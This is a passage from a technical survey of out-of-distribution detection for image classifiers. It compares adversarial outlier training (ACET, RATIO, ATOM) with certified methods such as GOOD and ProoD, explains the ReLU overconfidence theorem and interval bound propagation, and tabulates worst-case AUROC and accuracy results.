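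Augustin and colleagues developed a similar method, RATIO, which limits the search by L2 distance, with separate limits for ordinary images and outliers. Their preferred CIFAR-10 version sets these limits at 0.25 and 1.0, respectively. They tested it with a longer search that altered only the outliers. Worst-case AUROC was 84.3% for RATIO, 81.9% for ACET, 42.0% for a network trained with a search around ordinary images only, and 8.7% for outlier exposure. RATIO also correctly labelled 70.5% of ordinary images altered at a distance of 0.5, compared with 65.0% for the network trained with a search around ordinary images only. On CIFAR-100, worst-case AUROC was 54.5% for RATIO and 14.6% for outlier exposure.

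RATIO was also easier to train than ACET. With ACET, the search seemed to stop working partway through training a ResNet-50, so Augustin and colleagues used the smaller ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, ACET failed even with the smaller network. They had no such trouble with RATIO, perhaps because the search around ordinary images stabilises training.

### Choosing the outliers and shortening the search

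Many outliers in a large collection are so easy to reject that searching around them teaches the network little. *ATOM* (2020), by the same five researchers as ALOE, illustrates this with clusters of points. If the training outliers are scattered across the plane, the boundary around the ordinary points can be loose. Choosing outliers close to the boundary tightens it and leaves a margin, so small changes to an outlier can't move it across the boundary.

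ATOM picks the hardest outliers for the next pass through the training data. As the survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) explains, it then searches for the worst image near each of half these outliers and trains the network to put the altered images in an extra "reject" class. ATOM thus combines the reject class with ACET's idea of training on the worst image nearby.

A 40-step search takes a lot of computation because it adds 40 forward and backward passes through the network for every outlier in every batch. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) uses a single step instead, which lowers the outlier's energy rather than directly raising confidence. Its outliers come from a GAN trained only on the known classes, so it needs no outside collection of outliers.

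Training with the search improved detection of unaltered outliers, but adding random noise instead produced much of the same gain. On CIFAR-100, with energy as the score, average AUROC was 84.4% for outlier exposure with the generated images, 91.1% after adding random noise to them and 93.7% with the one-step search. Random noise therefore produced 6.7 of the 9.3 points gained, and 2.8 of the 3.0 gained on CIFAR-10. Random changes may make the training outliers more varied, which helps with new outliers even if it does little against a search.

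Botschen and colleagues also found that their networks resisted altered outliers better than networks trained with ordinary outlier exposure. However, they tested this only with a one-step search, much like the one used in training, so the result is weak evidence about resistance to searches with hundreds of steps. Surprisingly, longer searches during training made detection worse.

### Why a failed search proves little

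A measured worst-case AUROC is an upper limit on the true value, because a better search might find images that the first one missed. The 11.0% for outlier exposure is therefore solid evidence of failure, but the true value for ACET could be much lower than the measured 74.5%.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, showed how wide the gap can be. The ATOM researchers had reported near-perfect results under search for their own networks and for networks they had trained with ACET. Those networks were meant to withstand changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.031. Meinke and colleagues tested them with better searches and a limit of only 0.01. The table shows the worst-case AUROC they found.

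| Method | Known classes | Photographs from the other CIFAR set | House numbers | Classrooms | Blurred noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | CIFAR-10 | 14.4% | 8.6% | 40.0% | 18.8% |
| ATOM | CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| ACET | CIFAR-10 | 80.5% | 87.6% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| ACET | CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

Both ATOM networks and one of the two ACET networks had almost no protection against image changes a third as large as those they were supposed to withstand. The other ACET network, trained on CIFAR-10, withstood these smaller changes.

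The earlier searches probably failed because they follow the slope of the network's confidence uphill, and outlier training can flatten that slope by rewarding uniformly low confidence around outliers. In a network of ReLUs, units that output zero whenever their input is negative, the slope can vanish completely. If every unit in one layer outputs zero, small changes to the image have no effect on confidence, so the search stays where it started, even though a region of high confidence may begin just beyond the flat patch.

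Suppose the classifier's confidence stays at 10% when pixel values change by up to 0.006, but at 0.007 a unit switches on and raises it to 99%. A search with a limit of 0.01 that starts at the original image has no slope to follow, so it stays at 10%. Starting from a different point within the limit may lead the search to an image with 99% confidence.

Meinke and colleagues started from several versions of each outlier, including one with reduced contrast, three random points within the limit and three copies with a little noise. They combined several gradient-based searches with one that needs only the network's outputs and can try 5,000 changes per image. Bitterwolf and colleagues had already found that the best starting point depends on the network. For digits, large random changes often put the starting point in a flat region, so they started closer to the original image and tried raising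 its contrast. They also reused altered images that had fooled other networks. Without those images, CEDA would have looked much more resistant than it was, and they warn that some of their figures may still be too high.

The same problem can affect training. ACET trains the network on the images that its search finds. If the network's confidence becomes flat near the outliers but stays high a little further away, the search returns harmless images, the loss is low, and training does not correct the remaining errors. This would fit the trouble that Augustin and colleagues had with ACET, though they did not establish the cause.

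Results for ACET also vary greatly between training runs and set-ups. With CIFAR-100 photographs as outliers for a CIFAR-10 network, its worst-case AUROC was 74.5% in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests and 80.5% for the network from the ATOM researchers. When Meinke and colleagues retrained both methods with their own architecture and with outliers from OpenImages, another large photo collection, ACET scored 4.0% and ATOM 21.7%. For the retrained CIFAR-100 networks, with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, ATOM scored 50.3% and ACET 1.4%, but ATOM's gain came with much lower accuracy. A good result for one network is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on another. Neither method provides a certified bound, which would remove this uncertainty for a given network and neighbourhood.

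### Images far from any given outlier

Even a perfect search of this kind would miss most fooling images, because the tests start from a given outlier and stay close to it. Nguyen and colleagues instead let their evolutionary search go wherever confidence rose. SPOOF, which starts from an all-black image, can change a black pixel to any colour in one step. With a limit of 0.01, a search from the same image could not turn even one pixel white.

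The neighbourhoods are also tiny compared with the space of possible images. A limit of 0.01 lets each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR image vary over at most 2% of its range, so one neighbourhood covers at most 0.02 to the power of 3,072 of the whole space. That fraction has more than 5,000 zeros after the decimal point. The neighbourhoods of 50 million training outliers together cover at most 50 million times as much, which still leaves more than 5,000 zeros. Any protection outside the neighbourhoods has to come from features the network has learned to use or ignore, and the search during training doesn't check that protection directly.

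Augustin and colleagues came somewhat closer to an open-ended search. They altered photographs of outliers to raise confidence in a chosen class, within an L2 distance of up to 3, or about 0.05 per pixel value if the changes are spread evenly. In the CIFAR-10 examples they show, the altered images acquired features of the chosen class. ACET and RATIO gave more reasonable confidence on these images than a network trained with a search around ordinary images only, which became overconfident before strong features appeared.

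This is encouraging, because an image with clear cat features is no longer a fooling image if the network labels it "cat". But the evidence is a selection of pictures rather than a count of failures, and the search started from photographs, not noise or a blank image.

Botschen and colleagues included fooling images among their test outliers, but took them from the collection published by Nguyen and colleagues. Those images came from searches against older networks, so they test whether a new network rejects old fooling images. None of these papers reports repeating the original evolutionary search, which had no distance limit, to find new fooling images for the finished network.

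## Limits of ordinary networks and methods with proven bounds

A proof can establish whether high-confidence errors exist when a search has failed to find any. Hein and colleagues proved that an ordinary ReLU network, however it was trained, becomes certain of some class far enough from its training data. Other researchers have since changed the network so that they can prove an upper limit on its confidence.

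### Why scaling up an image makes a ReLU network certain

A ReLU passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. As long as the same ReLUs stay on and the rest stay off, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The network's finitely many on-off patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own linear formula. Convolutions, pooling and skip connections don't change this.

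The theorem is about multiplying every pixel value of an image x by a growing factor α. For almost any x, confidence in some class then approaches 100%. The proof has four steps:

1. As α grows, the scaled image αx moves along a straight line. Each region is convex, which means that the line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the moving image can't leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, it must enter a last one and stay there.
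2. In that region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where the weights vₖ and the constant aₖ no longer change.
3. The class with the largest vₖ·x eventually has the highest logit, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
4. As the lead grows, softmax gives that class a confidence approaching 100%.

The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest vₖ·x. A tie requires either a very special direction or two classes with identical weights throughout the last region. Hein and colleagues consider such identical weights hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

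Suppose a network has only the classes cat and dog, and in the last region the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 0.4α − 1. At α = 1 the difference is −0.6, so the network predicts "dog" with 64.6% confidence. At α = 2.5 it assigns 50% to each class. At α = 10 it predicts "cat" with 95.3% confidence, and at α = 20 with 99.9%.

Training on outliers can reduce the slope of 0.4 or change which class wins, but confidence still approaches 100% unless the slope is exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 delays this, but confidence still reaches 99.9% at about α = 175. Using several networks doesn't solve the problem either. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that many other measures of uncertainty, including some computed from several ReLU networks, also settle at fixed values far from the data. Adding a reject class for outliers might help because that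 class could win, but the theorem doesn't determine which class wins.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) says that people often overstate the scope of such results, and that this theorem is about ReLU. The proof does not cover vision transformers, for example, because they contain other kinds of unit. They are not safe either, since fooling images have been found for them.

### Units that respond only near the data

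A radial basis function (RBF) network, by contrast, gives all classes nearly equal probability when the input is far from all its stored training images. Each unit compares the input x with a stored image xₗ and outputs exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), which is 1 when the two are identical and approaches zero as the distance grows. Each logit is a weighted sum of these outputs, so every logit is close to zero when the input is far from all the stored images.

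Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest stored image satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) × log(A / log(1 + Kε))

A is the total difference between the weights of any two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, no class gets a probability above 11% once the distance r exceeds 2.64. Doubling A to 200 raises that distance only to 2.77, because the units' outputs fall quickly with distance. But RBF networks generalise too poorly to replace ordinary networks in practice.

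### Scaled images and valid images

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly prove that any valid image gets high confidence. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so an image with one fully bright pixel can't be scaled up.

They tested both cases on 10,000 images of uniform noise. For each image, they found the smallest scaling factor that gave 99.9% confidence. They then returned the scaled images to the valid range by setting every value above 1 to 1, and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence. The table compares ordinary training with ACET.

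| Known classes | Median factor, ordinary training | Median factor, ACET | Overconfident after return to valid range, ordinary training | Overconfident after return to valid range, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

As the theorem predicts, every network, including those trained with ACET, gave high-confidence errors when inputs were scaled by a large enough factor. For the ACET network trained on digits, that factor was too large to matter in practice.

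The last two columns matter more because they concern images that a camera could produce or a file could store. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and capping the values at the maximum makes about 88% of them fully bright, which gives a pale image with scattered dark and coloured specks. Ordinary networks were overconfident about nearly all such images. ACET mostly corrected this, but the house-number network still gave more than 95% confidence to half of them. Those images lie outside the neighbourhoods that ACET searched during training.

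### Adding models of where images lie

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change to the network's architecture could remove the problem far from the data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, made such a change. Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), keeps the ReLU classifier but adds two density models, one estimating how common an image is among ordinary images and the other how common it is among outliers. With densities d_in and d_out, and n classes, the probability of class y is

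(d_in × classifier's probability of y + d_out × 1/n) / (d_in + d_out)

The classifier's output stays almost the same where ordinary images are much denser than outliers. Each of the n classes gets a probability of about 1/n where outliers are much denser. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the added models affect confidence but not the predicted label.

Each density model is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, which are bell-shaped bumps. The method uses this crude description of images because more powerful generative models can assign high probability to the wrong images, and their behaviour far from the data is hard to control. A Gaussian mixture's behaviour there depends on the widths of its bumps. Training keeps every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest one for ordinary images, so the outlier density falls more slowly with distance from the data and eventually dominates.

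For example, one ordinary bump and one outlier bump might share a centre, with the outlier bump twice as wide and the ordinary bump 100 times as high there. With ten classes, confidence then can't exceed 99.1% at the centre, 96.1% two widths of the narrow bump away, 27.9% at four widths and 10.0% at six, even if the classifier itself assigns 100% probability to one class.

The same formulas also limit confidence across a whole neighbourhood of an image. For each of 200 images of uniform noise, Meinke and Hein calculated the largest neighbourhood in which CCU's confidence provably stays within 1.1 times the minimum, or 11% with ten classes. They then searched these neighbourhoods, using 500 steps and 50 random starts, for images that other networks classified with higher confidence than the median ordinary photograph. For the CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training and with outlier exposure,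 the search succeeded every time. Against ACET, it never succeeded on CIFAR-10 but did for 3.5% of the noise images on CIFAR-100. CCU can't fail this test because its proof covers the same neighbourhoods.

CCU's guarantee doesn't extend to outliers that resemble ordinary images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a search that could change each pixel value by at most 0.01 cut CCU's AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs from 93.0% to 23.3%. For changes limited per pixel value, the proven ceilings on confidence were useless even for uniform noise, because they exceeded the highest confidence on any ordinary test image. CCU's distance measure weights some directions much more heavily than others, so a neighbourhood that contains every permitted change is too large to certify.

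### Carrying limits through the layers

To get a useful ceiling around photographs, Bitterwolf and colleagues turned to interval bound propagation. This technique replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper limit that hold for every image in the neighbourhood. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, a pixel value x starts with the limits x − ε and x + ε. For each unit in the next layer:

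- the upper limit combines positive weights with the inputs' upper limits, and negative weights with their lower limits
- the lower limit does the reverse
- the ReLU then turns any negative limit into zero

A tiny network with two pixels, two hidden units and the classes cat and dog illustrates the calculation. If the pixel values are 0.5 and 0.2 and each can change by at most ε = 0.1, the first pixel ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3.

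| Hidden unit | Value for the original image | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4) | 0.4 | 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 |
| h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4 |

Let the cat logit be 3h₁ + h₂ and the dog logit h₁ + 2h₂. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so the method bounds that difference directly. The cat logit minus the dog logit is 2h₁ − h₂, which is at most 2 × 0.7 − 0 = 1.4. The original image gets 64.6% confidence for "cat", and no image in the neighbourhood can get more than 80.2%. The reverse difference is at most 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so confidence in "dog" can't exceed 55.0%, and the bound on confidence in either class is 80.2%. Bounding the two logits separately would have allowed a difference of up to 2.4 and given a bound of 91.7%.

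The 80.2% ceiling is valid but loose. The calculation combined the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, but no single image produces both. The largest difference that any image in the neighbourhood can reach is 1.2, which gives 76.9%. This gap tends to grow over many layers. The reason is easier to see when the calculation uses the centre and half-width of each interval, as in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). A layer multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of its weights, so effects that would cancel out in a real image add up instead.

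According to *Position* (2025), a position paper on certified robustness, linear relaxation methods typically give tighter bounds than interval propagation, but interval propagation is more general. It also takes about as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network, so researchers can run it on every training image. Training then adjusts the weights to narrow the intervals.

### Training the ceiling itself

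Guaranteed out-of-distribution detection (GOOD), the method Bitterwolf and colleagues built on these intervals, trains a network to have a low ceiling around each outlier. Let Uₖₗ be the upper limit on the amount by which the logit of class k can exceed that of class l, with Uₖₖ = 0. The confidence in class k is then at most

1 / (exp(−Uₖ₁) + exp(−Uₖ₂) + … + exp(−Uₖₙ))

and the ceiling is the largest of these values over all the classes. Early in training the limits are so wide that minimising this expression directly causes numerical problems. GOOD instead uses m, the largest Uₖₗ for a given outlier:

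average of −log p_y(x) over ordinary images + λ × average of log(m²/2 + 1) over outliers

If m is 1,000, the logarithm reduces its contribution from 500,001 to 13.1. The loss is zero only when m is zero, meaning all logits are provably equal throughout the neighbourhood. Adding the full outlier term at once can still make the network give uniform outputs for every image, so the researchers increased both λ and ε gradually.

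The networks trained on 50 million images from 80 Million Tiny Images. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.3 for digits, 0.03 for house numbers and 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, enforcing the ceiling on every outlier also lowered confidence on ordinary images, because the training outliers still included pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes. The researchers therefore enforced the ceiling on only a chosen share of the outliers in each batch, those with the smallest losses. For the rest, they penalised high confidence only at the image itself.

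The guaranteed AUROC is calculated using the upper bound on each outlier's confidence instead of its actual confidence. No search within the permitted limit can find a lower AUROC.

| Known classes | Share of outliers with enforced ceiling | Test outliers | AUROC, unaltered | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | Pictures of clothing | 100.0% | 78.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 100% | Handwritten letters | 99.0% | 3.3% |
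| House numbers | 100% | CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | CIFAR-100 photographs | 70.0% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | House numbers | 75.5% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | CIFAR-100 photographs | 85.6% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | House numbers | 94.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | Classrooms | 93.3% | 55.2% |

None of the test sets appeared in training. For the house-number classifier, the proven upper limit on confidence around each CIFAR-10 photograph averaged 14.5%, which ruled out high confidence around most of these outliers.

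The results on CIFAR-10 are much weaker. With the ceiling applied to 80% of the outliers, the network detects unaltered outliers well, but its guaranteed AUROC on two of the three photographic sets is below 50%, so the proof doesn't rule out performance worse than guessing. The network is still provably better than outlier exposure in the worst case, since searches cut that method's AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs to 11.0%. Guarantees for individual images can be strong. GOOD's confidence on the chimpanzee photograph that fooled outlier exposure after a tiny change provably stays below 22.7% for every change of up to 0.01.

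The digit network's best and worst results were both on handwritten letters. Its average confidence on unaltered letters was 27.1%, compared with 87.9% for outlier exposure, although its training outliers were web photographs. Its confidence was highest on "i" and "l", which can look like the digit 1. But the average upper bound on its confidence was 99.2% when the letters could be changed by up to 0.3, so there was almost no proof that confidence would stay low. A search within that limit lowered the AUROC to 53.8%. The guaranteed minimum was 3.3%, so the true worst case lies between those two figures.

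Interval propagation gave every network trained without it an average upper bound on confidence of 100.0% and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.0%. This included the ACET networks, which had resisted searches for high-confidence errors well. The bounds were too wide to show anything, so these results are not evidence that the networks failed.

The guarantees weaken gradually as the permitted change exceeds the one used in training. For the house-number network, doubling the permitted change reduced the guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-10 photographs from 98.1% to 82.9%. For the CIFAR-10 network with the 80% share, tripling it reduced the guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs from 42.3% to 32.6%.

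### A classifier and a separate certified detector

GOOD asks one network to classify images and to keep its intervals narrow. In practice this requires fairly shallow networks, which limits accuracy. Meinke and colleagues separated the two tasks in ProoD, short for provable out-of-distribution detector. A small certified network estimates q, the probability that an image is ordinary, while an unrestricted classifier estimates the class probabilities. With c as the classifier's own confidence, ProoD's confidence is

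q × c + (1 − q)/n

Ideal outlier exposure would produce the same formula, but q would come from within a single network, where nobody can bound it. In ProoD, q comes from a detector network designed for interval propagation. Since the classifier's confidence c can't exceed 1, the combined confidence can't exceed (1 − 1/n) × q + 1/n. For ten classes, if q is at most 0.2 throughout a neighbourhood, the combined confidence there is at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28, even if a search finds an input that makes the classifier completely certain.

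The detector is simpler to train than GOOD because it has one output and so needs only one upper limit per outlier, while GOOD needs one for every pair of classes. Meinke and colleagues trained the detector to give ordinary images a high q and to keep the upper limit on q low around outliers. They then froze it and trained the classifier with outlier exposure applied to the combined output. The detector is 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for a GOOD network.

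An adjustment to the detector weakens the guarantee considerably. The detector's training loss gives equal weight to ordinary images and worst-case outliers, so the detector rates ordinary images as too likely to be outliers. To correct this, the researchers added a constant to the detector's logit before training the classifier. On CIFAR-10 the constant was 3, which multiplies an image's odds of being ordinary by about 20. In the example above, q = 0.2 would become 0.83, and the ceiling would rise from 28% to 85%. The researchers chose the constant using training outliers, aiming for the strongest guarantee that didn't reduce performance on unaltered outliers.

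The table compares ProoD with outlier exposure for changes of up to 0.01. The nine animal groups come from ImageNet, and the training outliers for the other networks came from OpenImages.

| Known classes | Test outliers | Outlier exposure, unaltered | Outlier exposure, worst found | ProoD, unaltered | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 91.1% | 0.9% | 89.8% | 46.1% |
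| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 97.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred noise | 99.9% | 1.5% | 99.9% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 77.4% | 0.2% | 76.6% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 92.3% | 0.0% | 91.5% | 19.7% |
| Nine animal groups | Flowers | 96.9% | 0.2% | 96.9% | 57.5% |
| Nine animal groups | Aircraft | 99.7% | 0.4% | 99.8% | 67.4% |

ProoD detects unaltered outliers about as well as outlier exposure and also has a meaningful worst-case guarantee. It works on larger images too, for which Meinke and colleagues knew of no earlier worst-case guarantees. Of the objects tested on these larger images, flowers had the weakest guarantee, probably because some of the animal photographs show insects on flowers.

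The guaranteed AUROCs in these tests were at most 1.4 points below the lowest AUROC that a search found, so they are very close to ProoD's true worst case. Calculating the limits more tightly would therefore gain very little. The detector itself limits ProoD, because it separates even unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of only 62.9%.

The benefit also disappears at a common operating threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, searches found altered versions of at least 98.7% of the outliers in each main test set that ProoD accepted, about the same as for outlier exposure. These altered outliers receive lower confidence than many ordinary images but higher confidence than the least confident 5%. A system that uses such a threshold would need a much stronger detector.

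The detector can also be added to a classifier already in use without retraining it, but this lowered the guaranteed AUROC from 46.1% to 44.7% for CIFAR-100 photographs and from 57.5% to 50.1% for flowers.

### ProoD far from the data

A second guarantee addresses the original ReLU theorem. The detector is a ReLU network, so its logit could grow without limit as an image is scaled up. Meinke and colleagues prevent this by making all the weights in its last layer negative. The ReLUs just before that layer never output negative numbers, so if any of them keeps growing, it can only lower the logit. Then q approaches zero, and confidence approaches 1/n.

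For example, if one unit's output grows as 0.5α, its final weight is −0.8 and the constant is 3, then the detector's logit is 3 − 0.4α. At α = 10 the logit is −1, so q is 0.27 and confidence with ten classes is at most 34.2%. At α = 20 confidence is at most 10.6%. In the cat and dog example, a slope of 0.4 instead of −0.4 led to near-certainty.

The proof requires at least one unit in the last hidden layer to keep growing. Meinke and colleagues searched for 100 directions in which the detector's output might stay high, and it fell to zero in all of them. When they moved away from CIFAR-100 photographs in random directions, the average confidence of every other network they tested except GOOD rose to its maximum. GOOD's confidence stayed low because the units before its last layer had all switched off, but nothing guarantees this in every direction.

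### Later work on certified detection

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) extends ProoD's design. It places a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove an attacker's changes to ordinary images, and runs a certified detector in parallel. As in ProoD, the detector brings confidence down to 1/n far from the data.

Randomised smoothing is a different way to get a proof. It runs a network on many copies of an image with random noise added, and how much the results agree determines a distance within which the decision can't change. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) used it to find defects in manufactured goods. For one category of product, the guaranteed AUROC was 98.2% for changes up to an L2 distance of 0.2. This is small, since changing every pixel value of a CIFAR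 image by 0.01 gives a distance of 0.55. Stronger noise can certify larger distances, but it may also hide the defects.

*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) lets a smoothed classifier output "uncertain". A CIFAR-10 classifier did so more often on 200 pictures of telephones and keyboards from CIFAR-100 than on ordinary images. The test was small, and its outliers were easy to distinguish. The method's main guarantee applies to ordinary images, where it limits confident switches to a wrong class.

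Interval propagation is still at the core of all the recent leading methods of certified training, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. That paper and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) both deal with keeping the correct label on ordinary images, not with outliers. Their techniques might still help build better detectors, since ProoD can use any method that produces an upper limit. Such methods can also handle a growing range of architectures, though *Position* notes that they were limited to a few types until recently.

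*Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) certifies a detector for tables of numbers. Its bound held for every test point outside the ranges the detector had learned, but the certified version had a lower average AUROC (85.1% compared with 90.8%). One of ProoD's main advantages on images is that it avoids such a loss.

### Valid images that no proof covers

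GOOD and ProoD can calculate a proven ceiling on the classifier's confidence for any image, but nothing guarantees that the ceiling will be low. Researchers can only measure how low it is on the outliers they have collected. A low average ceiling on images of house numbers or aircraft is therefore experimental evidence, not proof, that ceilings will be low for future outliers.

The guarantee far from the data describes what happens as pixel values grow without limit, but valid images have bounded pixel values. Within that range, ProoD's detectors can perform poorly despite the guarantee. The CIFAR-100 detector, used on its own, separated blurred noise from ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 29.6%. In most pairs, it scored the noise as more likely to be ordinary than the photograph. The complete system detected unaltered noise well because its classifier had learned to assign it low confidence,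 but the guaranteed AUROC was 9.0%.

A fooling image could exploit both weaknesses at once if the detector gave it a high q and the classifier gave it a near-certain label. It could be anywhere in the valid range except close to an outlier with a low ceiling, and it would not contradict any of the proofs. An evolutionary search with no distance limit might find such an image, but the GOOD and ProoD papers do not report trying one.

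## Effects on accuracy and confidence for ordinary images

Outlier training changes weights that the network also uses for its known classes, so learning to reject aeroplanes as outliers could cause it to make more mistakes on cats. Researchers usually measure this effect with clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images from the known classes that the network labels correctly. In most tests, clean accuracy changes by less than one percentage point. The network's confidence on the same images can change far more, even when accuracy stays the same.

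### Accuracy with and without outlier training

The table combines results from several papers, with error rates converted to accuracy. The extra-class results come from Nguyen and colleagues, and the Wide ResNet results from Hendrycks and colleagues. Meinke and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and the nine animal groups, and Bitterwolf and colleagues tested GOOD. The ResNet-50 result on CIFAR-100 comes from *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara and Aizawa, 2026). The rows marked "noise" come from the original CEDA and ACET experiments.

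| Training | Known classes | Network | Accuracy without outliers | Accuracy with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, fooling images | Handwritten digits | LeNet | 99.1% | 99.0% to 99.2% |
| Extra class, fooling images | ImageNet | AlexNet | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| Outlier exposure, fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Outlier exposure from the start | CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 94.8% | 95.7% |
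| Outlier exposure | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| Outlier exposure | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.4% | 77.3% |
| Outlier exposure, fine-tuning | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| Outlier exposure | Nine animal groups | ResNet-50 | 96.3% | 97.1% |
| CEDA, noise | Handwritten digits | LeNet | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| CEDA, noise | House numbers | ResNet | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| CEDA, noise | CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 91.1% | 91.1% |
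| CEDA, noise | CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 68.0% | 67.3% |
| ACET, noise | Handwritten digits | LeNet | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| ACET, noise | House numbers | ResNet | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| ACET, noise | CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 91.1% | 91.6% |
| ACET, noise | CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 68.0% | 67.8% |
| ACET, photographs | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 93.4% |
| ACET, photographs | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.4% | 73.0% |
| ATOM | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 93.6% |
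| ATOM | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.4% | 68.3% |
| GOOD, all outliers | Handwritten digits | Shallow convolutional | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| GOOD, all outliers | House numbers | Shallow convolutional | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | CIFAR-10 | Shallow convolutional | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.4% | 77.2% |
| ProoD | Nine animal groups | ResNet-50 | 96.3% | 97.3% |

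Many of these differences are too small to interpret. The CIFAR test sets have 10,000 images each, so an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The drop in accuracy from fine-tuning the Wide ResNet amounts to 11 images in 10,000.

Accuracy also varies randomly between training runs. On CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured 90.7% accuracy for outlier exposure and 88.6% for CEDA, although the two methods are very similar and used the same network and outliers. Their GOOD variants ranged from 88.5% to 90.4%, and the least accurate variant enforced the confidence ceiling on only 20% of the outliers.

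Accuracy can also seem to rise because the test set has become easier. After retraining their ImageNet network, Nguyen and colleagues tested it on a validation set that combined the original 50,000 photographs with 2,000 fooling images. Measured accuracy rose from 57.4% to 59.0%, but accuracy on the photographs alone stayed at 57.4%. A network that labelled every fooling image correctly and did no better on the photographs would score 59.0%. The same effect occurred with the digit networks. By the fifteenth network, accuracy on the enlarged validation set had risen from 99.06% to 99.21%, but on the original digits it was 99.05%.

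### GOOD's weak baseline

On CIFAR-10, networks trained with and without GOOD both reach 90.1% accuracy. Both have five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. GOOD is restricted to shallow networks like these because interval bounds become too loose in deeper ones. The comparison doesn't measure any accuracy lost to this restriction, which the guarantees require.

An ordinary ResNet-18 reaches 95.0% accuracy. Replacing it with GOOD would roughly double the errors, from 5.0 to 9.9 per 100 images. When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD with OpenImages as the outliers, it made 12.6 errors per 100. On CIFAR-100, the same settings produced only networks with accuracy below 25%.

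Longer training could explain GOOD's apparent gain of 0.8 points on house numbers. Bitterwolf and colleagues started GOOD from a network already trained with CEDA and continued training for 900 epochs, while they trained the baseline for 420.

ProoD avoids the restriction because its certified detector is separate from the classifier. The detector never changes which class scores highest, so adding it to a trained classifier doesn't change the predicted labels. Accuracy can change only if the classifier is retrained.

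### Why accuracy might fall

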